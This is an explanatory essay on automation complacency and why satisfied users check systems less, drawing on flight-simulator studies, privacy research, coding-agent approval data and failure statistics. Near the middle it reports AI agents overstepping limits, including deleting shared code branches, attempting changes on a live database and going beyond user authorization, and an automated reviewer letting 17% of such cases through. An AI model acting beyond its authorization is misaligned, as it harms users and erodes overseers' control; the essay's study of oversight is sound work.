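# Why people who are satisfied with a system resist oversight of it

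## What does it mean to resist oversight of a system that works?

People rely on many systems that somebody has to check, such as autopilots, trading programs, credit scores and, more recently, AI models. An old worry is that when these systems perform well, operators watch them less closely, customers stop asking whether anyone else is watching, and some customers side with the company when a regulator steps in. Psychologists have studied parts of this in the laboratory, and political scientists have studied other parts in disputes over popular companies. The worry is greatest for systems that fail rarely but badly, because long periods without failure give people reason to relax.

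A programmer starts using a coding agent, an AI program that edits files and runs commands on its user's computer. In the first week, the programmer reads and approves every action the agent proposes. Three months later, the programmer lets the agent run without approval and looks at the results. This programmer is fictional and more extreme than most, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) documents a real trend in the same direction. People use automatic approval more as they gain experience with Claude Code, the AI company's own coding agent, although they also interrupt the agent more often.

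The programmer may have let oversight go because they came to trust the agent, or because they were sick of the prompts. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026), which announces a new feature in another coding agent, reports that many users switched approvals off altogether after enough interruptions, and quotes a complaint from someone "really tired of approving every single request". The programmer may also have handed the job to something else. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), new sessions on several of the company's plans have, since August 2026, started with an automated check that reviews each action in the person's place, so a newcomer may never go through the week of careful clicking. Satisfaction, irritation, delegation and a new default setting can all produce the same behaviour, but the worry concerns only satisfaction.

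### What counts as oversight

Overseeing a system means checking it with the power to correct or stop it. The overseer may be the operator, an outside auditor or a regulator. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight by the same two parts, monitoring and intervening, and adds that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have the control to do something about it. Someone who watches a screen without access to the controls therefore can't oversee the system, and a stop button is of little use to someone who doesn't know what normal operation looks like.

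Oversight also happens at different levels. In Gaube and colleagues' examples, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient, a system designer watches for drift in a model's performance across many tasks, and a hospital's compliance officer can order a model to be retrained. The programmer who stops approving commands has given up the kind of checking the radiologist does, whether or not anyone does the other two kinds.

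The operator's own monitoring is the form of oversight closest to the system. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, people who monitor systems the act classes as high-risk should be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and halt it safely with a "stop" button. They should also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. A related problem is automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less than its risk warrants and so missing failures.

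*Frontier AI Auditing* defines an outside audit of the most advanced AI as "rigorous third-party verification" of a developer's safety and security claims, plus an evaluation of its systems and practices, based on access to non-public information. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires large AI companies to undergo yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

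Disclosure duties are less demanding. California's law of September 2025, which AGORA's *California SB 53* summarises, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, and it sets up a channel for reporting critical safety incidents. New York has a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. A published report becomes part of oversight only when someone who reads it, such as a regulator or a court, can make the company change something.

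Licensing makes permission a condition of doing the work. A US bill, not yet law, would create a federal department to issue permits for work on "advanced" AI and decide what counts as advanced (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). Governments can also seek power over systems that already exist. *Article 93* of the EU act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and US senators have been negotiating a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

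Each of these forms can involve either police-patrol or fire-alarm oversight. Police-patrol oversight inspects routinely, whether or not anyone has complained, as the yearly audit in Illinois does. Fire-alarm oversight acts when affected people complain. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is an example. It lets a company that builds its product on somebody else's AI model report that the model's provider has broken the rules. Users' satisfaction affects fire-alarm oversight far more than police-patrol oversight, because people who are happy with a system have little reason to complain.

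### Ceasing to check, not asking, and opposing

"Resisting oversight" can mean three different behaviours. People may stop checking a system themselves, as the programmer did. They may fail to demand that anyone else check it. Or they may oppose the people who try, by voting against a rule, signing a company's petition or writing to a legislator.

People also meet a system in different roles, as operators who supervise it, users who benefit from it, and citizens who vote on the rules for it. The programmer is an operator while the agent runs, a user when the finished code arrives, and a citizen on election day, and may want different things in each role. *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2020) treats this split as central to the politics of large technology companies. It argues that people who think of themselves as consumers value convenience and side with the company, but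 that the same people are much readier to accept regulation when events remind them that they are citizens. Culpepper and Thelen use the term platform power for the political influence that a company gains because consumers who depend on its service oppose rules that threaten it. Some companies work to mobilize these consumers. In introducing an interview with Thelen, the political science site Good Authority gives the example of Google, which used its own services to lobby Australians against laws that would make it pay for news.

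Clicking "approve" without reading does not show that people don't care about oversight, or that they would not want a regulator. Privacy researchers have debated the same kind of inference. The "privacy paradox" is the observation that people say they value privacy highly but give away their personal data for very little, and some commentators infer from it that governments should regulate privacy less. Solove (2021), in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, replies that this inference takes several unsupported steps, from one choice about one piece of data in one shop, to how people value that data everywhere, then to all their data, and finally to how they value privacy itself. In Solove's example, a woman who would give a retailer her address for a dollar would not give it to a stalker. She may also care little about her own privacy and still want other people to have the right to theirs.

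Similarly, how carefully a programmer checks an AI agent doesn't show whether they support government oversight of AI companies. Checking an agent takes time and attention every day, all of it from the person doing the checking. Telling a pollster that the government should check AI companies takes a few seconds. Opposing a law also takes effort, and usually some belief that the law would do harm. Someone who finds the daily checking tedious may want a professional to do it instead, so less checking could go together with more demand for oversight. Conversely, an engineer who reads every command carefully may think a licensing law is clumsy and campaign against it.

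It can even be unclear what a person is opposing. The Senate draft that Stan describes would give the federal government a new power over AI models and override the states' own AI laws, so someone who opposes the bill may be resisting federal oversight or defending state oversight.

### What a good record leaves out

When people say that a system works, they are nearly always talking about its track record, meaning the outcomes they have been able to see so far. A track record can look good for reasons that have little to do with safety.

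The bad event may not have happened yet. Suppose the programmer's agent would delete a database that has no backup once in a hundred thousand commands. This is a tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss. The programmer would probably see three clean months with or without this flaw, because a short record can rule out frequent failures but not rare ones. Outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew at the time, makes the problem worse, because each unread command that does no damage later seems not to have needed reading. Averages can also mislead. Anthropic calls its headline figures on agents reassuring but warns that "these averages can obscure deployments at the frontier", where agents act more independently and more is at stake.

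The harm can also fall on people other than the satisfied user, which is called third-party harm. If the agent leaves a security hole in a shop's payment page, the shop's customers lose their card details, and the programmer may hear about it late or never. The programmer's satisfaction can be sincere and still be no evidence about whether others were harmed.

People also usually cannot observe what would have happened without the system. An employer who screens job applications with software sees how the people it hired turned out but never learns how the rejected applicants would have done, so a filter that rejects good candidates can look excellent for years. Publishing the software's code would not supply the missing facts. The employer would need some kind of comparison, such as interviewing a few randomly chosen applicants whom the filter rejected.

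A system is opaque when secrecy or complexity hides its workings from the people it affects. A rejected job applicant, for example, cannot tell whether the software weighed her experience or her postcode. People who cannot see how a system works can judge it only by its outcomes, so gaps in its track record matter most when the system is opaque.

Some relaxation of oversight is reasonable when a system has run well for a long time in conditions like those it will meet next. Gaube and colleagues describe the most demanding kind of effective oversight as one in which people intervene when there are errors and otherwise trust a system that is functioning well, because needless intervention carries its own risks. Checking less becomes complacency only when the risk warrants more checking, and someone has to estimate that risk by means other than counting days without an incident.

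### The claim in a strong and a weak form

The strong form of the claim is that people fight attempts to check a system *because* it serves them well. The weak form is that satisfied people watch the system less and ask for less oversight, without necessarily minding if somebody else watches it.

The best evidence for the strong form would be an improvement that people did not choose, followed by greater political opposition to oversight. For example, a service might improve in one city but not in a similar one, and residents of the first city might then become more likely to sign petitions against auditing it. A correlation between liking a system and opposing rules for it would be much weaker evidence, since people who distrust regulators may also be quicker to adopt new technology. Another possible explanation is status quo bias, which means preferring an arrangement more than its merits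 justify because it already exists. This bias would lead people to defend a mediocre system about as readily as a good one.

Many rules threaten to make a service more expensive or slower, or to remove it. If satisfied users fight those rules but accept an audit that leaves the service unchanged, they are protecting the service, not objecting to oversight itself. Evidence that satisfied users support regulation as firmly as everyone else would count heavily against the strong form of the claim. So would campaigns in which only the company opposes regulation and its users do not take part.

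The weak form of the claim needs separate tests for attention and for demand, and it could be true of one and false of the other. On attention, it would be supported if people monitored less as a clean record grew, with workload and the number of prompts held constant, and then missed failures they would once have caught. It would fail if experienced operators only switched to another way of watching and caught just as many failures. On demand, it would be supported if interest in rules fell while a system ran smoothly and returned after it broke. Finding that satisfied people rank oversight as high as dissatisfied people do would count against it.

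Silence is the hardest response to interpret. People who do not ask for oversight may be content, but Solove points out that resignation is a rational response to a task too large for any individual. He also notes that shoppers in the European Union may hand over personal details without much thought where the law already restricts what shops can do with them. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, emphasizes that people who cannot tell how large a risk is make choices that look careless to others. Legislators' silence is no easier to interpret. Culpepper and Thelen argue that politicians leave popular platforms alone partly because they anticipate users' anger, so a rule can fail to appear even if no user has opposed it.

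## Why do people stop checking a machine that is usually right?

Aviation researchers worried about this long before coding agents existed. By 1976, NASA's system for collecting reports of aviation incidents had a category for complacency, which its manual defined as self-satisfaction that may lead to poor vigilance, based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The definition included satisfaction, but nobody had measured its effect on vigilance. An investigator could write "complacency" on a form after a crew missed something, even though the crew might just as well have been busy or badly trained.

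In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported two experiments that they described as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier technical report for the US Navy, describes the main experiment in detail.

### The flight-simulator experiments

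Twenty-four adults did three jobs at once on a computer that simulated parts of a cockpit. They used a joystick to keep a target in the centre of a window, pumped fuel between tanks to hold the levels steady, and monitored four gauges whose pointers sometimes drifted out of range. The first two jobs were always manual, but a program handled the gauges. When it detected a fault, a red light came on and the program corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

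Everyone worked through twelve ten-minute blocks, with 16 gauge faults in each. For some participants, the program caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between those two levels from one block to the next. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the program was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

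Participants whose program had constant reliability caught 33% of the faults it missed, while those whose program's reliability varied caught 82%. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, gives these averages. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block. The experimenters switched the program off for the last two blocks, so participants had to find every fault themselves. The constant-reliability group then improved but still did not reach the other group's level.

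Parasuraman and colleagues could rule out several simple explanations. Both groups had been good at spotting faults when they did the job by hand. The variable group was no slower to respond and did no worse on the joystick and fuel tasks, so it did not stay vigilant by neglecting its other work. In the second experiment, where watching the gauges was the only job, people caught nearly everything the program missed, whether or not its reliability varied.

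Oddly, the level of reliability made no significant difference. Participants whose program missed seven faults every ten minutes were about as bad at catching them as participants whose program missed two. The first group's program missed a fault roughly every minute and a half, but these reminders that it was fallible didn't help. There were only about six people at each level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result fits poorly with the idea that people relax because a machine performs well. As far as this experiment goes, they relaxed because its performance was constant, as the researchers had predicted. The researchers drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's notion of "premature cognitive commitment", a fixed view of a device that a person forms on first encountering it and that similar encounters reinforce.

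Later experiments conflict with earlier ones on whether the level of reliability affects monitoring. Parasuraman and Manzey's review describes work in which people detected fewer failures as reliability rose. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had participants fly a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays, and tested whether they noticed a single automation failure across three sessions. They also found that monitoring got worse as an already reliable system became more reliable. Perhaps programs that catch 56% and 87.5% of faults are both visibly flawed, and people relax further only when failures become rare enough to forget about. That would reconcile the results, but it is a guess, because the experiments also differ in other ways.

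Even if people get worse at catching failures as a machine improves, the person and the machine together may still do better. If participants caught 33% of the program's failures, one with the weaker program would let through nearly five of the sixteen faults in a block, and one with the stronger program would let through between one and two. A better machine makes the overall result worse only if the person's attention falls faster than the machine's error rate. Complacency is a reason to expect less from the human backup than its designers planned for, but not a reason to prefer a less reliable machine.

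Real autopilots fail far less often than twice in ten minutes. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, came closer to real conditions by having the automation fail only once in a thirty-minute session. When people had other flight tasks to do, more of them noticed a failure in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who had only the complex monitoring task noticed it equally well early and late. People given a simple monitoring task also did worse late in the session, and competing tasks can't explain that decline.

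An earlier experiment had found no complacency. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, tested whether controllers who rely on a computer aid would be less able to detect its occasional failures. Participants watched simulated air traffic with or without the aid. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, the aid failed twice in a two-hour session, and people who had it were slower to respond to the first failure but not to the second. The usual explanation for the lack of complacency is that participants had nothing to do except watch. That fits the 1993 result for people who had only the gauges, although two failures are weak evidence for a null result.

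### Where the attention goes

Most researchers in this field now accept an explanation based on attention. A person with several jobs has to divide their attention among them, and a job that a machine is doing can wait. People automate a job largely so that they can attend to others. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of the three cockpit jobs at a time, and people generally got better at the jobs they still did by hand. But they didn't see much of what the automation was doing. When the experimenters had it make occasional small slips, participants reported noticing half of them on the joystick task, 40% on the gauges and 25% on the fuel.

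Eye-tracking supports this account. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave air traffic controllers an automated aid that failed to flag a conflict between two aircraft. The controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less than those who caught it. But looking isn't always enough. Parasuraman and Manzey also discuss people who had the contradictory information on their screen and still followed the machine.

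Their review concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not cure it. The design of the 1993 experiment suggests why practice might fail. When a participant missed a fault, the pointer went back to normal after ten seconds and the work continued. Participants got feedback when they caught a fault, but a miss looked the same to them as a period without faults. A programmer who approves a bad command without reading it may similarly see no sign of the mistake for weeks.

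Fatigue also matters. Performance on long monitoring tasks tends to decline over time, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) measured how much mental workload and stress people reported. They concluded that monitoring is demanding and wears people down, and rejected another group's proposal that people drift into "mindlessness" and withdraw their effort. If so, a supervisor who tells a tired operator to pay attention is asking for more of something the operator is running out of. Fatigue could also explain why people in the 1996 experiment got worse at a simple task with nothing to distract them.

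Researchers usually divide automation bias, or over-reliance on a system's output, into two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a doctor overlooks a tumour that the software did not mark. In a commission error, a person does something wrong because the machine recommended it, as when a doctor orders a biopsy of healthy tissue that the software marked. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias overlaps with complacency and that attention is central to both. They report that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that teams show it as well as individuals. These findings are discouraging for Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which relies partly on overseers staying aware of automation bias.

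### Two objections

Some safety researchers think complacency is not a real explanation. Sidney Dekker, the best known of them, and Erik Hollnagel argue in *Human factors and folk models* (2004) that "complacency" belongs to folk psychology. An investigator finds that a crew failed to notice something, says the crew was complacent, and offers the failure to notice as the evidence. This renames the failure without explaining it, and no observation could prove the investigator wrong. It also blames the crew's character, when the fault may lie with whoever designed a cockpit that someone had to watch for hours.

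Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers had tied complacency to measurable behavior, such as how often people check a display and how many failures they detect. The reply works for laboratory studies such as the 1993 experiment, where the researchers predicted that constant reliability would make people miss more failures and could have been proved wrong. It works much less well for accident reports, where there is no comparison group and the investigator already knows that somebody missed something. Dekker's point about blame also still holds, because the cause in the experiments was how the work was arranged. The people who missed two-thirds of the failures in one arrangement would probably have caught nearly all of them in another.

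Moray and Inagaki objected in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that missing a fault doesn't show that an operator was complacent. A person with three tasks can't look at everything all the time, so even someone who monitors perfectly will sometimes be checking the fuel when a gauge drifts. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often a sensible person would look, given how often faults occur and how much harm a missed fault would do, and then find that the operator looked less often than that.

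This seems right, and it applies to the 1993 experiment. The experimenters had told participants to concentrate on the other two jobs, and a missed fault corrected itself ten seconds later with no consequences, so perhaps 33% was a reasonable effort. Two results count against that reading. First, the variable group caught far more faults without doing worse on the joystick or the fuel, so more checking apparently had no downside (unless it took some effort that the experimenters didn't measure). Second, participants did not look noticeably more often at a program that missed seven faults every ten minutes than at one that missed two, whereas a sensible sampler would have looked much more often.

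Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) addressed the objection more directly. In their simulated life-support system, an automated aid diagnosed faults, and the researchers knew exactly which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis. Participants often checked fewer readings than they needed, so people do sometimes check too little by a standard fixed in advance. Such a standard seldom exists outside the laboratory, though, and many people whom others call complacent may be dividing their attention quite well.

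### Approving and interrupting AI agents

Anthropic's February 2026 study of coding agents raises the same problem on a much larger scale. People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

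Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. That is plausible, and close to what Moray and Inagaki would expect of a sensible monitor. But nobody counted the mistakes that experienced users missed, so we can't tell from the data whether they catch as many as new users do.

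Users also interrupt agents for different reasons. When Anthropic had Claude sort half a million interruptions by cause, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% were because the user had received enough help to carry on alone. A person who stops an agent because it is slow is watching it, but perhaps not for errors. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more steering, and people who never came to trust the tool may have left before their 750th session. Either would change the averages without any individual changing their habits.

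Some of the drop in checking looks justified. Among Anthropic staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Across the company's broader business traffic, Claude classified only 0.8% of agents' actions as apparently irreversible.

In the same traffic, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of actions on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. This is surely true, but it means that people are less involved where the work is hardest to follow. Both percentages are probably too high, since Claude sometimes identified a human where there was none.

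It also matters that Anthropic sells the product. The company uses these findings to argue against requiring humans to approve every action, saying that such rules create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The argument may well be correct, and the number of approvals is a poor measure of oversight. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and that over time they develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention.

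The 93% acceptance rate does not by itself show that people are careless. If 95% of an agent's proposals are harmless, a careful reader should accept about 95% of them. To judge how well people check, we would need to know how many of the harmful proposals they accept, and Anthropic does not give that number. Harmful proposals do occur. Anthropic's internal incident log includes one case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared server, and another in which an agent tried to run changes on a live database.

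Anthropic's remedy was an AI model that now reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorized, and it let 17% of them through. The company says the model is a large improvement for people who had switched off the prompts entirely but arguably a step backwards for people who had read every prompt carefully, though nobody seems to know how many people did.

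### Checking without finding

Two laboratory studies from 2026 come closer to measuring what people miss when they oversee AI agents. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of twelve regular AI users. Several described the drift into inattention that the older literature would predict. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Others checked less because the task didn't matter much or they were in a hurry, and some noticed only afterwards that they had stopped checking.

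The researchers then had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made an automatic test fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a "silent" defect that the test did not catch. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that passing the test did not guarantee the code was correct.

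Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%), although they did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65. In many of those 65 cases they made the wrong checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. In one task, which involved adding up a customer's charges, the planted defect made the code ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have produced a balance other than zero. In five cases participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not realize what it meant.

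Participants also rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to fix. Skill at Python helped. Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents did not help. This is some evidence against the hopeful reading of Anthropic's data, in which people become better supervisors by using the tool more, though a laboratory exercise with short tasks is a limited test of it.

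These results need a different explanation from the 1993 ones. The cockpit participants could easily spot a drifting pointer but missed it because they were busy with other tasks. The programmers had only one task and still missed most of the silent defects. Checking a gauge takes little more than looking at it, but to check code, a person has to imagine how it might be wrong and then build a test for that, which even someone who pays attention throughout may never do.

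One result in the study resembles the older work. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. A visible failure seems to make people more alert, and a single success seems to undo that. But only six people were in the group with the gap, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty (participants fixed the defect 8% of the time in one and 75% in another). Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, and it doesn't support a stronger claim.

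People can miss an agent's mistakes even when it shows its work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve people, of an agent that browses the web for a user and gives a running account of its steps. In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Only half of the participants who encountered this error noticed it, and none of them got to the right answer. One participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after remarking that the agent wasn't even on the official website.

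In the second study, participants judged answers that the agent had already produced, using one of three kinds of summary. They recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, which may explain part of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process looked reasonable, which reassured them even though it didn't guarantee a correct result.

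For the third study, the researchers built an improved interface around the checklist. Participants found errors faster with it, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the original display. Twelve people is a small sample, and everyone in the first two studies worked for a large technology company. The direction of the result is still worrying, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed the interface specifically to make errors easier to find.

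None of these experiments offered participants an outside checker, so they can't show whether inattentive people would object to one. The little that participants volunteered suggests they might welcome one. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed knew that accepting work unread was "not good" and called it a problem of discipline. Half of the participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study wanted the agent to ask them more questions before going ahead, preferably all at once.

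## How much does a good track record prove?

People may be right to check a machine less as it keeps working. A machine that fails often will probably fail early, so each success is some evidence that failures are rare. Checking also takes time and money that people could spend on something else.

Self-driving taxis show how strong this case can be. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study of about 50 million miles driven by cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. The cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Over the whole distance, that is about 64 crashes instead of about 203, a difference far too large to explain by chance. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) reports Waymo's own figure of 841 fewer injury crashes than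 human drivers would have had over 271 million miles. Anyone who wants a human safety driver in every car should have to explain what benefit would justify the extra salary.

Human checking can also add very little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that the best policy was to let the AI decide alone when it was confident and send uncertain cases to people. Under that policy, giving people the AI's predictions to help them decide had negligible further benefit.

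In November 2026, California called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company paused freeway rides nationwide after repeated incidents in construction zones. Waymo's cars can have a low crash rate overall and still be hazardous in freeway construction zones, because an average over millions of ordinary miles contains little information about those zones.

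### The rule of three

Suppose a system has worked n times without failing, and each use has the same unknown chance p of failure, independent of the others. The probability of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. Statisticians usually reject a value of p if it would give such a run less than a 5% chance, so the largest value they don't reject satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

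Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They credited the Canadian statistician Hanley, who had published it in 1983. A surgeon who has done an operation 60 times without a death can rule out death rates above 5%, but the true rate could still be close to 5%.

The bound matters more when many people use the same system. After 10,000 clean uses, the failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a system used 50 million times a day would fail 15,000 times a day. One person making 30 requests a day would need nearly a year to reach 10,000, and would understandably feel that they knew the system well by then.

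Even millions of miles without a death can leave a wide range of possible death rates. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles. A robotaxi fleet that drove 50 million miles without a death could still have a true rate of up to six per 100 million.

The bound of 3/n is a cautious limit, not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that basing later decisions on such limits can backfire, and that analysts should use everything they know, including what they knew before the record began. This is a fair objection. After 10,000 clean uses, someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would expect about 1 failure in 10,000, or 5,000 a day in the example. An engineer who had studied the design might reasonably expect far fewer. But much of the engineer's confidence would come from inspecting the system, which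 a good record is supposed to make unnecessary.

For some systems, no practical track record is long enough to prove the required reliability. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers software that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. A single copy under test would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average to 114 years.

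Airlines nevertheless fly new aircraft, and *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains how a growing record can justify this. A new type might make only about a thousand test flights before certification. Together with evidence about how carefully its makers built the software, those flights can justify confidence in the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. Six months without a failure then helps justify the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on. By 2014, the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes similar work on self-driving cars, in which staged deployment limits the risk while evidence accumulates.

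The satisfied user's argument is probably strongest when a system starts small and expands as its record grows, because people then never trust it much more than the evidence supports. This only works if somebody keeps looking for failures and can slow the expansion when they appear. A company that releases an AI model to hundreds of millions of people at once skips the small-scale stage.

Tests of language models have the same problem of scale. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a typical evaluation contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. The researchers found a way to estimate risk even when a test produces no failures. A model's answers vary between attempts, so a query that got a safe answer may still have had a small chance of a dangerous one. They estimated that chance for each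 test query and extrapolated from the highest estimates to a much larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Those forecasts are imprecise, but a tester who only counted failures might have had nothing to extrapolate from.

### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that uses are independent, conditions stay the same and somebody would notice a failure. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, argues that assessors must take such requirements literally, and gives examples of what happens when they don't.

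If the 10,000 uses are 100 different requests repeated 100 times each, and the system always handles the same request the same way, the record contains only 100 tests, and the bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 100. Uses also stop being independent when a system carries something over from one to the next. A program that slowly fills its memory could pass 10,000 one-hour sessions, each after a fresh start, and then crash whenever somebody leaves it running for a week.

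One of Ladkin's examples of changed conditions is software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives an unusual combination of inputs. The supplier's records contain no failures because ordinary customers never send that combination. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends it, the software will fail repeatedly, even though all the other inputs match the old ones. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals at all. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Years of operation without failures under good GPS reception could not have revealed this dependence.

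A record still has some value after conditions change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculated how much for a self-driving car that has driven in a city through the winter without failing and is about to drive there in summer. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure are worth about 120 such summer scenarios, even though the car and the roads are the same. This figure is only an illustration, because it depends on the numbers the researchers chose and on a deliberately pessimistic method. Updating the car's software would raise a further problem, because the old record would be for software the car no longer runs.

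If people notice only one failure in ten, a clean record puts the rate of *noticed* failures below 3/n and the rate of all failures below 30/n. The system in the earlier example could then be failing 150,000 times a day instead of 15,000. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that an institution learns only from the errors its reviewers catch, and that reviewers catch a smaller share when they have too much to read. Suppose 2% of an AI's outputs are wrong, and reviewers get 1,000 outputs a week and catch 80% of the errors. They find 16 and miss 4. If the volume rises to 4,000 and the overloaded reviewers catch only 15%, they find 12 and miss 68, so their manager sees fewer errors although more are getting through.

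### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule is to check something when the expected benefit is greater than the cost, that is, when p × d × L > c. Here p is the chance of a failure, d is the chance that a check would catch it, L is the loss that catching it would avoid, and c is the cost of the check.

In an invented example, one in 1,000 of the coding agent's commands would do $2,000 of damage, and the programmer would catch half of those by reading them first. Reading a command takes 30 seconds, which costs 50 cents if the programmer earns $60 an hour. It saves an average of $1 (0.001 × 0.5 × $2,000), so the programmer should read each command.

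Now suppose that the programmer bears only a tenth of the loss, and the rest falls on customers whose card details leak. Reading a command still costs the programmer 50 cents but now saves them only 10 cents on average, so they stop reading. Each unread command leaves the programmer 40 cents better off, on average, and the customers 90 cents worse off. The programmer, who may be attentive, has judged the risk correctly and is following the same rule as before with a smaller L.

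With the same numbers, a programmer who bore the full loss would find it worth reading the agent's work until its error rate fell below 1 in 2,000. A programmer who bears a tenth of the loss stops reading at 1 in 200, when the agent is still ten times as error-prone. Between those two rates, everyone else is right to want somebody to check the agent's work, even though the programmer is right to be satisfied with it.

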